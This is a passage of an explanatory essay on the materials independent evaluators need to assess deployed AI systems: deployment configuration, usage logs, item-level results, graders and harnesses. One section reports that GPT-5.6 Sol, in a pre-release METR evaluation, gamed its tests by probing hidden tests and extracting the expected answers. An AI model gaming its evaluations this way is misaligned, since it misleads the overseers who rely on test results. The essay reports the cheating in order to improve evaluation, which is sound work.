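# What independent evaluators need beyond weights and code to assess deployed AI systems

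## What a deployed AI system contains besides weights and code

A deployed AI system is a machine-learning model plus everything that shapes its behaviour for real users: instructions, settings, filters, tools and the software that serves it. Weights are the numbers learned in training that define the model. Code is the software that trains and runs the model. An independent evaluator is a person or organisation that tests or audits the system from outside the companies that developed and deploy it. An auditor is an evaluator who checks claims or compliance against a standard. An evaluator who has only the weights and code is missing much of what determines how the system behaves for users.

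An online electronics shop might run a customer-service assistant on its website, using a model rented from a hosting company. A customer asks whether she can return opened headphones. The product harness, which is the software that passes messages between users, the model and its tools, first runs her question through a filter for abuse. It then assembles the text that the model will receive. This text starts with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the customer never sees (be polite, discuss only orders and products, promise no refund without checking the order). The conversation so far comes next, along with a few passages on returns found by searching the shop's documents. A router may choose between a large model and a cheaper small one.

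The serving software then produces the reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The model gives every candidate token i a score z_i, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The operator sets the temperature, T. The lower T is, the more often the system picks the top-scoring token. Another setting, top-p, limits the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold such as 0.95. The host also chooses the numerical precision. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, which is called quantization, saves money and slightly changes the scores. If the model outputs a request for the customer's order, the harness runs the lookup and returns the result to the model. Another filter checks the finished reply, and the harness writes a log entry.

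The deployment configuration consists of the system prompt, sampling settings, model routing, numerical precision, filters, tools and tool versions in use at a given time. Any of these can change overnight while the weights stay the same. The documents that the assistant searches can also change, and operators often refresh them continuously (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*).

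Someone testing the shop's assistant would normally replace the product harness with an evaluation harness, which gives test tasks to a model, runs its tool calls and collects its answers. The evaluation harness does the same work as the product harness but can differ from it in every detail. A run record contains the messages, tool calls and tool outputs of one run, step by step. An operational log is a deployed system's continuing record of its use, settings and errors. Cesarano and Monperrus list requests, outputs, retrieval results, tool calls, delays and errors among its usual contents. An incident record describes one harmful or unintended event, with its evidence, cause and remedy. For example, the shop would write one if its assistant promised every customer a refund.

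### Black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

The standard vocabulary for what an evaluator may see comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which took part of it from software testing. With black-box access, an evaluator chooses inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities. White-box access lets the evaluator see the weights, the activations (the intermediate values a model computes) and the gradients (how the result would shift with each weight), and fine-tune the model (train it further). The paper adds outside-the-box access, which covers information about how a company built and deployed the system, including methodology, source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the findings of internal evaluations.

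Black-box access is enough to run test sets and attack the system by hand. Gradient-based attacks, fine-tuning and the study of internal mechanisms need white-box access or something close to it. Reviewing a developer's methods or source code needs outside-the-box access, which white-box access does not include. An evaluator could therefore have full white-box access to the model behind the shop's assistant and never see the instruction about refunds. Casper and colleagues focus mainly on the limits of black-box audits. Their definition of outside-the-box access includes deployment details in a long list but does not mention usage logs. *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), addresses deployment more directly. It states that evaluators will frequently, though not always, need the software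 and technical artifacts to run a model "in its functional environment", and that they may also need to know how a company decides on changes.

### The argument for more than weights and code

The argument has three premises:

1. A system's behaviour in use depends on its deployment configuration.
2. Nobody can recover that configuration from the weights and the code.
3. Evaluators can learn how often harm occurs only from records of use.

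If all three premises are true, an evaluator needs the configuration and the records to draw conclusions about the system in use, and not just about the model. The first premise is the easiest to test because, if it is true, behaviour can change while the model stays fixed.

### Cases in which behaviour changed and the model did not

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, is the best-known example. Early on 14 May 2025, it began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa with users who had asked about other things, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and, in a statement carried by IT-Online, promised to publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*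 (2025) noted that the company had also blamed an unauthorised modification for an incident in February.

A worse episode began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, when xAI updated code upstream of the chatbot and the update added deprecated instructions to Grok's input. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update stayed live for 16 hours, according to the company's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. In a statement reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". xAI looked for the instructions responsible by ablation (removing parts of a prompt and observing what changes), and Willison (2025) quotes the three it named. The instructions were to speak bluntly and not fear offending the politically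 correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together they led Grok to reinforce any hate speech already in a thread.

xAI had an obvious interest in blaming a few lines of text, and the lines are probably not the whole explanation, since a model with different training might have stayed civil under them. The premise needs less than that. It needs only that the same weights behaved differently under different instructions, which is what xAI's ablations found. An outsider who wanted to check would need the exact text that reached the model that night.

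Faults in serving software can degrade a model's answers even when the prompt hasn't changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, traces weeks of complaints about the company's Claude models to three infrastructure bugs. From 5 August, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The second bug, a misconfiguration on 25 August, gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so the answer to a question in English might contain a few Thai characters. The third bug was in a compiler, the program that translates code for a chip. A change to the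 token-selection code exposed this bug, and the software sometimes dropped the most probable token. Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the degradation that users were reporting, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

A later postmortem, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, concerns the product layer. It traces users' complaints to three separate changes:

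| Change to Claude Code | Start | End | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Users found the tool less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions once idle for over an hour | 26 March | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Prompt line capping text between tool calls at 25 words and most final answers at 100 | 16 April | 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

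Cesarano and Monperrus count prompt templates among the artifacts whose behaviour one can infer by inspecting them. The line about word counts is a fair counterexample, because it looks harmless and Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without seeing a regression. None of the three changes affected the API, the interface through which programs send requests directly to the model. An evaluator who tested Opus 4.6 through the API that March would therefore have tested a system that still worked as before.

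Companies' accounts of their own failures are a thin base for a general premise, but outside measurements point the same way. Many firms host open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and so one model runs under many configurations at once. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a statistical test for whether a host serves the model it names. The test draws answers x from the host and answers y from a reference copy, and compares them through a function k that measures how alike two strings are:

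MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

The maximum mean discrepancy is near zero if answers from the two sources resemble each other as much as answers from the same source do. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 commercial endpoints (each one host's offering of one model) for four of Meta's Llama models failed the test. This result establishes alteration but not whether it did harm, because a different distribution of answers is not necessarily a worse one.

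*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) later measured the loss by comparing 19 endpoints for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On average, the six 8-bit endpoints scored 5.5 points lower than the thirteen 16-bit endpoints on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and 9 points lower on the 2025 AIME, an American school competition. Nine points is about three of that year's 30 AIME problems. (The paper gives the full spread between endpoints as 12.5 points in one place, but its lowest and highest scores, 41.5 and 51.0, are 9.5 apart.) Quick tests in the style of MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, showed no gap between the two groups.

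The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the official weights of three models on its own machines, following each developer's recommended recipe. In August 2026 it published how far commercial hosts fell short of that reference. On a test of tool calling, some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22%, compared with 37% for the reference, because hosts parse and format tool calls differently. Some hosts of GLM-5.2 cut answers off before the model had finished reasoning, and the most restrictive scored half the reference or less on a set of hard science questions. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference within the margin of error. Price is little help in telling hosts apart. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that most hosts charge within 5% of the official price for popular models, while their speeds vary far more.

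*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of chat products with their APIs. The researchers sent identical prompts to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families through both the API and the public chat interface. They used nine benchmarks and five trials per question, opened a fresh chat each time, switched off memory and, where they could, tools, and submitted both versions within seconds of each other. The systems scored 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average, but some gaps were much larger. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points worse in the chat product on a test of sycophancy, defined here as siding with whoever tells the story. The systems also ranked differently, with an average rank correlation of only 0.52 between API and interface. The researchers acknowledge a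 serious weakness, which is that part of the gap may come from different weights because providers do not reveal which version of a model answers in the chat window.

Not every setting affects benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a test of gpt-oss under different prompts and temperatures on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. Scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with so few questions the differences were not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues varied temperature and top-p for four models on two benchmarks and found no significant change in accuracy. By contrast, Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users reported to misused sampling settings. Kimi's API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons at length. The tests differ enough to explain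 the conflicting results. Wang and colleagues used short multiple-choice questions, whereas Kimi's checks include mathematics problems with an allowance of 98,304 tokens, where small errors can accumulate. The first premise is well supported for the configuration as a whole, but for any single setting it depends on the model and the task, and an evaluator cannot know in advance which settings are safe to ignore.

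### Whether weights and code reveal the configuration

The same weights can run under many configurations, so evaluators can't tell from the weights alone which one is in use. Code narrows the possibilities, but a repository may hold only a prompt template and default values, while the live values are stored in a database, on a server or with the hosting company. Anthropic's compiler bug, for example, appeared only at certain batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together) and involved a compiler flag that is on by default. Evaluators could not have learned from the model's code which batch sizes were in use on a given afternoon in August.

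Reconstructing a deployed system from outside does not work well either. Wang and colleagues took publicly circulating system prompts for five of the systems they studied and added them to the API requests. This made the API's answers nearly as variable from run to run as those of the chat products, but the average accuracy gap barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4. (These figures exceed the 3.4 above because they ignore direction, so gaps in favour of the interface and gaps in favour of the API no longer cancel out.) The circulating prompts may be old or incomplete, which limits what the experiment can prove about prompts, but it does indicate how closely a well-equipped outsider can reproduce a chat product with the materials available.

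What a deployed AI system contains besides weights and code depends on what "code" includes. Some companies keep prompts, filter rules and routing tables in the same repository as their software, with a history of what was live when, so handing over the code would also hand over the configuration. The July Grok incident suggests that an evaluator would still want the assembled input as well as the prompt file, because the bad instructions entered while software was assembling that input.

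### How often harm occurs

Suppose that requests to the shop's assistant fall into types, that type x makes up a share s(x) of all requests, and that the assistant does harm in a fraction h(x) of them. The overall rate of harm is

R = Σ_x s(x) · h(x)

Testing can estimate h(x), the rate at which the assistant fails on questions of type x. Suppose an evaluator finds that it wrongly promises a refund in answer to 10% of questions about opened goods. If 2% of its 10,000 daily conversations are about opened goods, 20 customers a day receive a false promise; at 20%, 200 do. The test result is the same in both cases. The evaluator can learn s(x), the share of conversations about each type of question, only from the record of what customers asked.

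Outside testing also could not have produced Anthropic's figures of 0.8%, 16% and 30%, because they count other people's requests. But Anthropic learned of the problem from user complaints rather than its logs, and it reports that its privacy controls kept engineers from examining many of the conversations they needed. The third premise is therefore best read narrowly. Complaints, journalism and court cases can establish that a harm happens, but measuring how often it happens requires a count of all uses, including harmless ones. Even a complete log misses harm that left no trace in the conversation, such as a customer who believed the false promise and never came back.

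### Two objections

An evaluator can build a working system from open weights, but testing it can't replace testing the systems people use. Artificial Analysis built reference deployments, which show what a model can do when it is run with care. The reference scored 37% on tool calling, while the worst hosts scored 22%. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, testing the reference instead of the hosts would have made little difference, but an evaluator could learn that only by testing the hosts. A self-built copy of the shop's assistant would differ even more from the deployed one, because it would lack the shop's system prompt, returns policy and order lookup. The developers of Kimi, who publish their weights, say that "the knowledge to run them correctly must be" open too.

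The other, stronger objection is that testing the live product also tests its configuration, even if nobody has written that configuration down. This is true, and a live test is better than any set of documents for finding out how the product behaves today for an account like the tester's. Its first weakness is that it cannot identify causes. If the shop's assistant refuses a question, the model may have refused or a filter may have stepped in, and Casper and colleagues observe that black-box access does not let an evaluator study the filters separately. An evaluator who cannot tell which happened cannot say whether the assistant will still refuse after the filter next changes.

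A live test also covers only the tester's own account at the time of the test. The July instructions to Grok lasted 16 hours, and Claude Code's word limit lasted four days. Rare faults are even harder to detect. During the routing error of August 2025, routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to return there, while one who started on the right server could test for a long time and see nothing. If the error had instead affected each Sonnet 4 request independently with a probability of 0.8%, a tester sending 100 requests would have had a 55% chance of hitting it at least once, since 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55. Even a tester who hit the fault would have received a somewhat poorer answer, hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between identical runs.

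Testing also has practical limits. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries per three hours, used one subscription tier per provider, and warn that terms of service may forbid this kind of automation. An evaluator who had the configuration could choose which states of the system to test and report which state the results describe.

### What openness standards cover

Standards for open AI models are an obvious place to look for a list of these materials. The most detailed is the Model Openness Framework, which White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, proposed and which the Linux Foundation's AI body issued as a stable specification in December 2024, in LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024). It sorts releases into three classes by completeness. Class III, Open Model, requires the architecture, the final weights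 and basic documentation. Class II, Open Tooling, adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model, and Class I, Open Science, adds the training data and intermediate versions of the weights. There are 17 components in all. Grouped by what they concern, they look like this:

| Concern | Components | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The model and its training | Architecture; final weights; intermediate weights; training, validation and testing code; datasets; preprocessing code; data card | 7 |
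| Evaluation | Evaluation results; evaluation code; evaluation data | 3 |
| Running the model | Inference code; supporting libraries and tools | 2 |
| General documentation | Technical report; research paper; model card; sample outputs (optional); model metadata (optional) | 5 |

For evaluation, a developer must name the version of any standard test, supply custom tests in full and release the raw outputs. The inference code must be sufficient to replicate the benchmark results, so this requirement concerns the developer's tests rather than a product. No component covers system prompts in live use, filters, routing rules, usage logs or incidents. The framework does include log files, but only those "generated during training", and it recommends rather than requires their release. White and colleagues complain that developers disclose little about guardrails or about whether they alter or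 filter prompts and outputs, but they did not make such disclosure a component. Slides from the Generative AI Commons, which maintains the framework, describe Class I as allowing "end to end analysis and auditing", which is a fair description if the audit concerns how a developer made the model. Even for that purpose, Hatta (2026) objects in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that someone who rebuilds a model from all 17 components may not obtain identical weights.

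The Open Source AI Definition, which the Open Source Initiative adopted in October 2024, requires developers to provide detailed information about the training data, the complete source code "used to train and run the system", and the parameters, "such as weights or other configuration settings". Under code, it lists data processing, training, validation and testing, tokenizers, inference code and model architecture. Under parameters, it lists intermediate checkpoints and the final state of the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, both of which come from training. These examples suggest that "other configuration settings" does not cover a system prompt or a temperature, although the phrase could be read to include them and the Definition applies to whole systems as well as to models.

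## Evaluation suites, their graders and their item-level results

Under the Model Openness Framework, developers should release the code, data and results of their evaluations. An outside evaluator needs a more detailed breakdown of these materials to judge how far to trust a score. An evaluation suite consists of test tasks, called items, and their graders, scoring rules and reference results.

Suppose the electronics shop hires a tester to measure how well its assistant handles returns, and the tester writes 500 customer messages. The construct is the ability or tendency the tester wants to measure, here giving correct advice on returns without promising a refund before checking the order. The tester writes a reference answer for each message, and a grader marks the assistant's replies. The grader can be a few lines of code, a person, or another language model working from a rubric (a written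 description of what earns each mark). A scoring rule turns the marks into a total. The shop's own staff could answer the same messages to provide a baseline. The tester also has to decide which items to exclude, such as those where the order lookup crashed.

| Part of the suite | What an evaluator cannot check without it |
|---|---|
| Items | Whether the questions are sound and resemble what users ask |
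| Construct | Whether the items fit the claim that rests on the score |
| Reference answers | Whether correct replies lost marks |
| Graders and rubrics | Whether another grader would give the same marks |
| Scoring rules | Whether the result depends on the way of counting |
| Human or AI baselines | Whether a score of, say, 83% is good or poor |
| Exclusions | Whether failures dropped out, and whether two systems answered the same items |
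| Result for every item | Where a system fails, and whether a gap between two systems is more than chance |

Official guidance covers most of these parts but leaves publication of the last one optional. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The January draft appears to be the current version, since the list of updates on NIST's website in early December 2026 includes newer drafts but no final AI 800-2. Its practices are voluntary. They include documenting whether a benchmark measures the target or only a proxy, and reporting confidence intervals or standard errors with scores, according to Smith (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*.

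The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (July 2026) builds on the NIST draft and is aimed at third-party evaluators. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. It advises that summary statistics are not enough on their own and that evaluators should keep full logs of the tested model and of any model that graded it, along with the model version, provider, code version and settings.

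The NIST draft only advises evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", as quoted in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University. The draft lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, but the Princeton researchers want NIST to treat it as a precondition for evaluating the safety of AI agents.

The network's document is also limited to existing tests with automatic grading, mostly of capabilities. It leaves out attacks on safeguards and tests of how likely a system is to behave in a certain way. It leaves agents (systems that use tools and act in several steps) largely to other guidance, though many of its practices apply to them. The document therefore only partly covers the shop's question, which is how often an assistant with an order lookup will make a false promise.

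### Items, reference answers and graders

A benchmark's items can measure something different from what its name suggests. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends that benchmark authors define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon and analyse the errors. To check whether they succeeded, an outsider has to read the items alongside the replies. The shop's tester might find, for example, that half the failed replies about returns gave the right advice but wrote the date in the wrong format.

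With results from many systems, an evaluator can also test the items. In classical test theory, which comes from educational testing, an item's difficulty is measured by the share of test-takers who get it right, and its discrimination is how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If weak systems pass an item and strong ones fail it, the reference answer may be wrong. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) presents a repository for this kind of work, OpenEval, with more than 10.7 million responses by 444 models to over 160,000 items. The paper also reports that newer models scored higher on MMLU-Pro than older models had on MMLU, even though MMLU-Pro was designed to be harder. From the total scores alone, an evaluator can't tell whether the newer models were more capable or had seen the questions in training.

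Errors in reference answers do particular harm when a test measures something subtler than accuracy. The Princeton researchers used τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose tasks resemble the shop's. Some of its answer keys were wrong, so an agent that confidently solved one of those tasks appeared overconfident. After the researchers restricted the test to verified tasks, almost every agent scored higher at predicting its own failures.

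Grading code can affect a score more than the system under test does. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the filter that extracts the final answer from a model's reply. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, although its output was identical. This was one model on one task, and most filters will differ less, but a reader who saw either score alone would have no reason to doubt it.

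When the grader is itself a language model, the network's advice is to validate its marks against human judgements on a representative sample. A lenient grader does less damage if it is equally lenient to everyone. Suppose two versions of the shop's assistant both answer 83% of messages correctly, and the grader accepts 98% of correct replies from each. It also accepts a tenth of version A's wrong replies but a third of version B's, because B writes more confidently. Their scores would be

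A: 0.83 × 0.98 + 0.17 × 0.10 ≈ 0.83

B: 0.83 × 0.98 + 0.17 × 0.33 ≈ 0.87

Version B scores four points higher but is no better. To detect this, an evaluator needs the grader's instructions, the version of the grader's model and the grader's marks on individual replies, plus human marks on a sample of replies from each version being compared. A single figure for the grader's agreement with people, pooled across versions, would hide the problem.

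### Why item-level results matter

Now suppose that the grader is sound, and that version A really does get 83% of the 500 items right (415) and version B 87% (435). Whether B is better depends on how often the two disagree. Items that both pass or both fail carry no information about which is better. Let b be the number of items that only A gets right and c the number that only B gets right. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be like the toss of a fair coin, and the difference c − b would have a standard deviation of √(b + c). McNemar's test, the usual test for paired results of this kind, therefore uses

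z = (c − b) / √(b + c)

A value of z beyond about 2 in either direction would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Two sets of results that fit the same totals lead to different conclusions:

| | Few disagreements | Many disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Only A right | 5 | 60 |
| Only B right | 25 | 80 |
| Items on which they disagree | 30 | 140 |
| Difference in score | 4 points | 4 points |
| z | 3.7 | 1.7 |
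| 95% interval for the difference | 1.9 to 6.1 points | −0.6 to 8.6 points |

With 30 disagreements, B is almost certainly better on questions like these. With 140, the evidence is too weak to say so. The totals allow any number of disagreements from 20 to 150, and so any z from about 4.5 down to 1.6. Someone who has only the totals has to treat the two runs as separate samples, which gives a z of about 1.8 in both cases and misses the clear improvement in the first. (The second case is close to the extreme. Two systems whose errors had nothing to do with each other would disagree on about 128 of the 500 items, and most systems find the same items hard.)

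The confidence intervals for two scores can overlap even when the difference between the scores is statistically clear. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department in a series by members of the international network, uses the same two scores, 83% and 87%, on a test of 100 questions. It gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89% for the lower score and warns that overlapping intervals may leave no statistical reason to prefer the system with 87%. With 100 questions this is right, however many of them the two systems disagree on. Even if they disagreed on only four, all in favour of the higher-scoring system, chance alone would make all four favour the same system one time in eight. With 500 questions the intervals still overlap, at roughly 80% to 86% and 84% to 90%, but the four-point lead is statistically clear if the systems disagree on only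 30 questions.

Item-level results are also useful after the test. In the case with 30 disagreements, the shop would want to read the five messages that A handled correctly and B did not. If B's replies to all five promise refunds that the shop doesn't owe, its higher score may not be a good enough reason to choose it.

The paired test treats the 500 messages as a sample of the questions that customers might ask. In its work on a companion document, AI 800-3, NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. It applied generalised linear mixed models, which estimate the effects of items and systems together, to 22 language models on three benchmarks. It found that in many cases the mixed models quantified uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. An evaluator who has only one total score per system cannot fit a mixed model.

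### Claims that compressed models are equivalent

Hosts and developers who compress a model, for instance through quantization, often claim that it performs as well as the original. Their evidence is usually a small difference between the two models' total scores. To support the claim, they would have to state a margin, such as 2 percentage points, and show that the true difference falls within it. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because a small test is likely to miss all but large differences.

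In August 2026 Singh published an audit of such claims, using a protocol and list of sources fixed in advance. The list had 17 entries: seven method papers, seven official model cards or blogs, and three vendor documents. One was ineligible because the recorded quotation did not appear in its source. None of the remaining 16 had declared a numerical margin in advance, and none released item-level outputs for the tasks its claim covered, though three released outputs for other tasks. Ten made the claim only in words, such as "negligible", and the other six gave a figure measured afterwards.

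Five of the 16 sources in Singh's audit reported too little for any numerical assessment. Of the other eleven, only one used fewer items than Singh's threshold for a 2-point margin. That count depends on an assumed rate of disagreement between the compressed model and the original, because outsiders cannot calculate the real rate without the item-level outputs. In an earlier version of the audit, Singh counted four undersized tests, then corrected the number after withdrawing a misreading of the protocol. Singh does not call any claim false, and the 16 sources are too few and too particular to represent the whole field.

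Item-level records, where they exist, show why the missing outputs matter. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons from public records, each between a compressed model and its original. One model was right and the other wrong on a median of 12% of items, but the median difference in score was only 2.2 points because gains and losses mostly cancelled out. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different items right. In the most extreme case, a 198-item test, the compressed model failed 34 items that the original got right and got right 34 others that the original failed. Some leaderboard comparisons were between two runs with no items in common, which readers could not have known from the published totals.

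Disagreement also determines how large a test has to be. If d is the share of items on which the models disagree and m is the margin, Singh puts the number of items required at about

n = 6.18 · d / m²

when the models really are equally accurate and the error rate is the usual 5%. Singh describes this as giving an 80% chance of confirming equivalence. The chance is in fact about 60%, because the result has to pass two tests, one against each end of the margin. For an 80% chance the factor would be about 8.56 instead of 6.18. With d at 12% and m at 2 points, the formula gives about 1,855 items, while an 80% chance would take about 2,570. The audit may therefore have counted too few undersized tests. Halving the margin quadruples the number. The difficulty of the questions does not enter the formula. By Singh's formula, MMLU typically needs 2,164 items at this margin, whereas GPQA, which is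 harder, needs 749 because models disagree less on it. GPQA-Diamond, with its 198 questions, could not normally support a claim this precise.

Singh also compared two popular compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, using the same calibration text (sample passages that guide the compression) for both. Drawing a different sample reversed their ranking in five of eight settings, so a buyer who chose between them based on a half-point gap would be choosing largely by luck.

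### Scoring rules and the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation

The choice of scoring rule can change a result even when everyone agrees on every mark. Suppose the tester runs each message five times, and the assistant has a 70% chance of answering correctly on each run. Its average score is 70%. If one correct answer in five is enough to pass, it scores 99.8%. If at least three must be correct, it scores 84%, and if all five must be, it scores 17%. The network advises testers to choose the rule that fits what they are trying to measure and to document it. The strictest rule best suits a shop that is liable for each false promise, while a programmer who can check five attempts and keep the best might reasonably prefer the most generous one.

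It is harder to choose a rule when the system has cheated. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, met this problem in its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model that it had tested on the same harness. It gave three estimates:

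| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range in which METR considers the suite reliable |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. The standard method, which counts cheated runs as failures, is sensible if the evaluation is meant to measure useful work, because a user who asked for working software and received a trick has not got what they asked for. But a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so this method may understate its ability. Discarding the cheated runs also affects the result, because it left no data for several of the long tasks that give METR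 the most information. That is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or about five and a half working years. Counting cheated runs as successes makes sense mainly as an upper limit, or as a measure of how good the model is at getting around restrictions.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. The independent evaluation therefore relied partly on the developer's own results. OpenAI also had the right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, although METR reports that the company's review did not change METR's conclusions.

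The two lower estimates also depend on how well METR detects cheating, because a run with undetected cheating counts as a success. METR had access to the model's raw reasoning, which makes detection easier. To check METR's judgement or apply a fourth rule, an evaluator would need the run records and a list of the runs METR flagged. METR adds that the prompts in its harness and the wording of the tasks may influence how often a model cheats.

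Testers who refine their prompts on the same items they use for the final score can inflate that score without cheating. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final run. Under that split, only 100 to 150 of the shop's 500 messages would count toward the reported score. An evaluator who receives the suite without a record of the split cannot tell whether the 87% came from items that weren't used for tuning.

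### Disclosure, contamination and misuse

There are good reasons not to publish a whole suite. Once items are public, developers may train on them, deliberately or not. This contamination means the score no longer predicts how a model will do on new questions. Some items, such as detailed questions and answers about weapons, are dangerous in themselves, and attackers could reuse a record of successful attacks on a model's safeguards.

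*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues for publishing item-level data by default wherever law and ethics permit, and treats contamination as a manageable drawback. ISED also favours openness by default but proposes that evaluators withhold part of every benchmark. It adds that this will substantially reduce the risk of contamination only if they withhold a large proportion, because developers can use published items to generate similar ones for training.

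Evaluators could avoid much of this disagreement by treating the items and the marks separately. The paired test needs only an identifier for each item and a record of whether each system got it right. For the shop's suite, that means 500 identifiers and 1,000 marks, with none of the text. To show that both systems received the same questions, the tester could publish a hash of each full prompt. A hash is a short code computed from the text, and it changes if the text does. Singh matched items in this way when comparing models. But a developer who could submit a model repeatedly and see every mark could work out the answer key to a multiple-choice test. Limits on repeat submissions, or a delay before releasing marks, would reduce this risk.

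Marks without items are not enough to check the construct, the reference answers or the grader. Someone trustworthy has to read the items for that. ISED suggests different levels of detail for different audiences, and applied to a suite its advice comes out roughly as follows:

| Audience | What it could receive | What to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Construct, methods, scoring rules, uncertainty, sample or synthetic items | Held-out items, dangerous content, attack methods |
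| Trusted bodies, such as government institutes | Sensitive items and results, after vetting and under controls | Anything they do not need for their task |
| The developer or owner of the system | Detailed findings, including vulnerabilities | Held-out items that it could train on |

Developers are the most awkward case because they need to see failures to fix them, but they are also best placed to train on the test. An evaluator can give them the records of failed runs on some items and hold back similar items for the next round. Testing itself can also reveal items, because an evaluator who tests a model through a company's API sends that company every question.

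Held-out items can also help detect contamination. If a system does much better on the published items than on the held-out ones, it has probably trained on the published set. But a small held-out set reveals only severe contamination. If the tester publishes a random 400 of the 500 messages and keeps 100, a system that scores about 83% would have to do roughly 8 points better on the published messages before chance became an unlikely explanation. An even split lowers that gap to between 6 and 7 points.

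An easier safeguard is a canary string, a unique run of random characters that the author of a test puts in every published file. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove the files that contain it. Outsiders can check whether a model can reproduce the string, which would suggest that it trained on the files. The method depends on developers' cooperation, and it fails when someone copies the questions to another website without the string.

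NIST has begun to run tests on items that developers never see. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme, AITE, is voluntary and will expand in four phases from a small set of tasks. NIST has cautioned against reading too much into the early results. According to the programme document (NIST, 2026), the public display will give the dataset, task, model, metric, scores and measures of uncertainty for each eligible model. The list does not mention item-level results. If NIST leaves them out, outsiders will not be able to run a paired test on two models with similar scores, though they will be able to trust that the questions were fresh.

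## Harness documentation and how it affects test results

Two testers can give the same 500 messages to the same model, mark the replies with the same grader and still report different scores, because each runs the model in a different evaluation harness. (Many papers call the harness a scaffold.) *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a harness as three procedures: C selects what the model sees, U carries out the model's output and updates the state of the task, and T determines when the run ends. From a starting state s₀, the harness repeats

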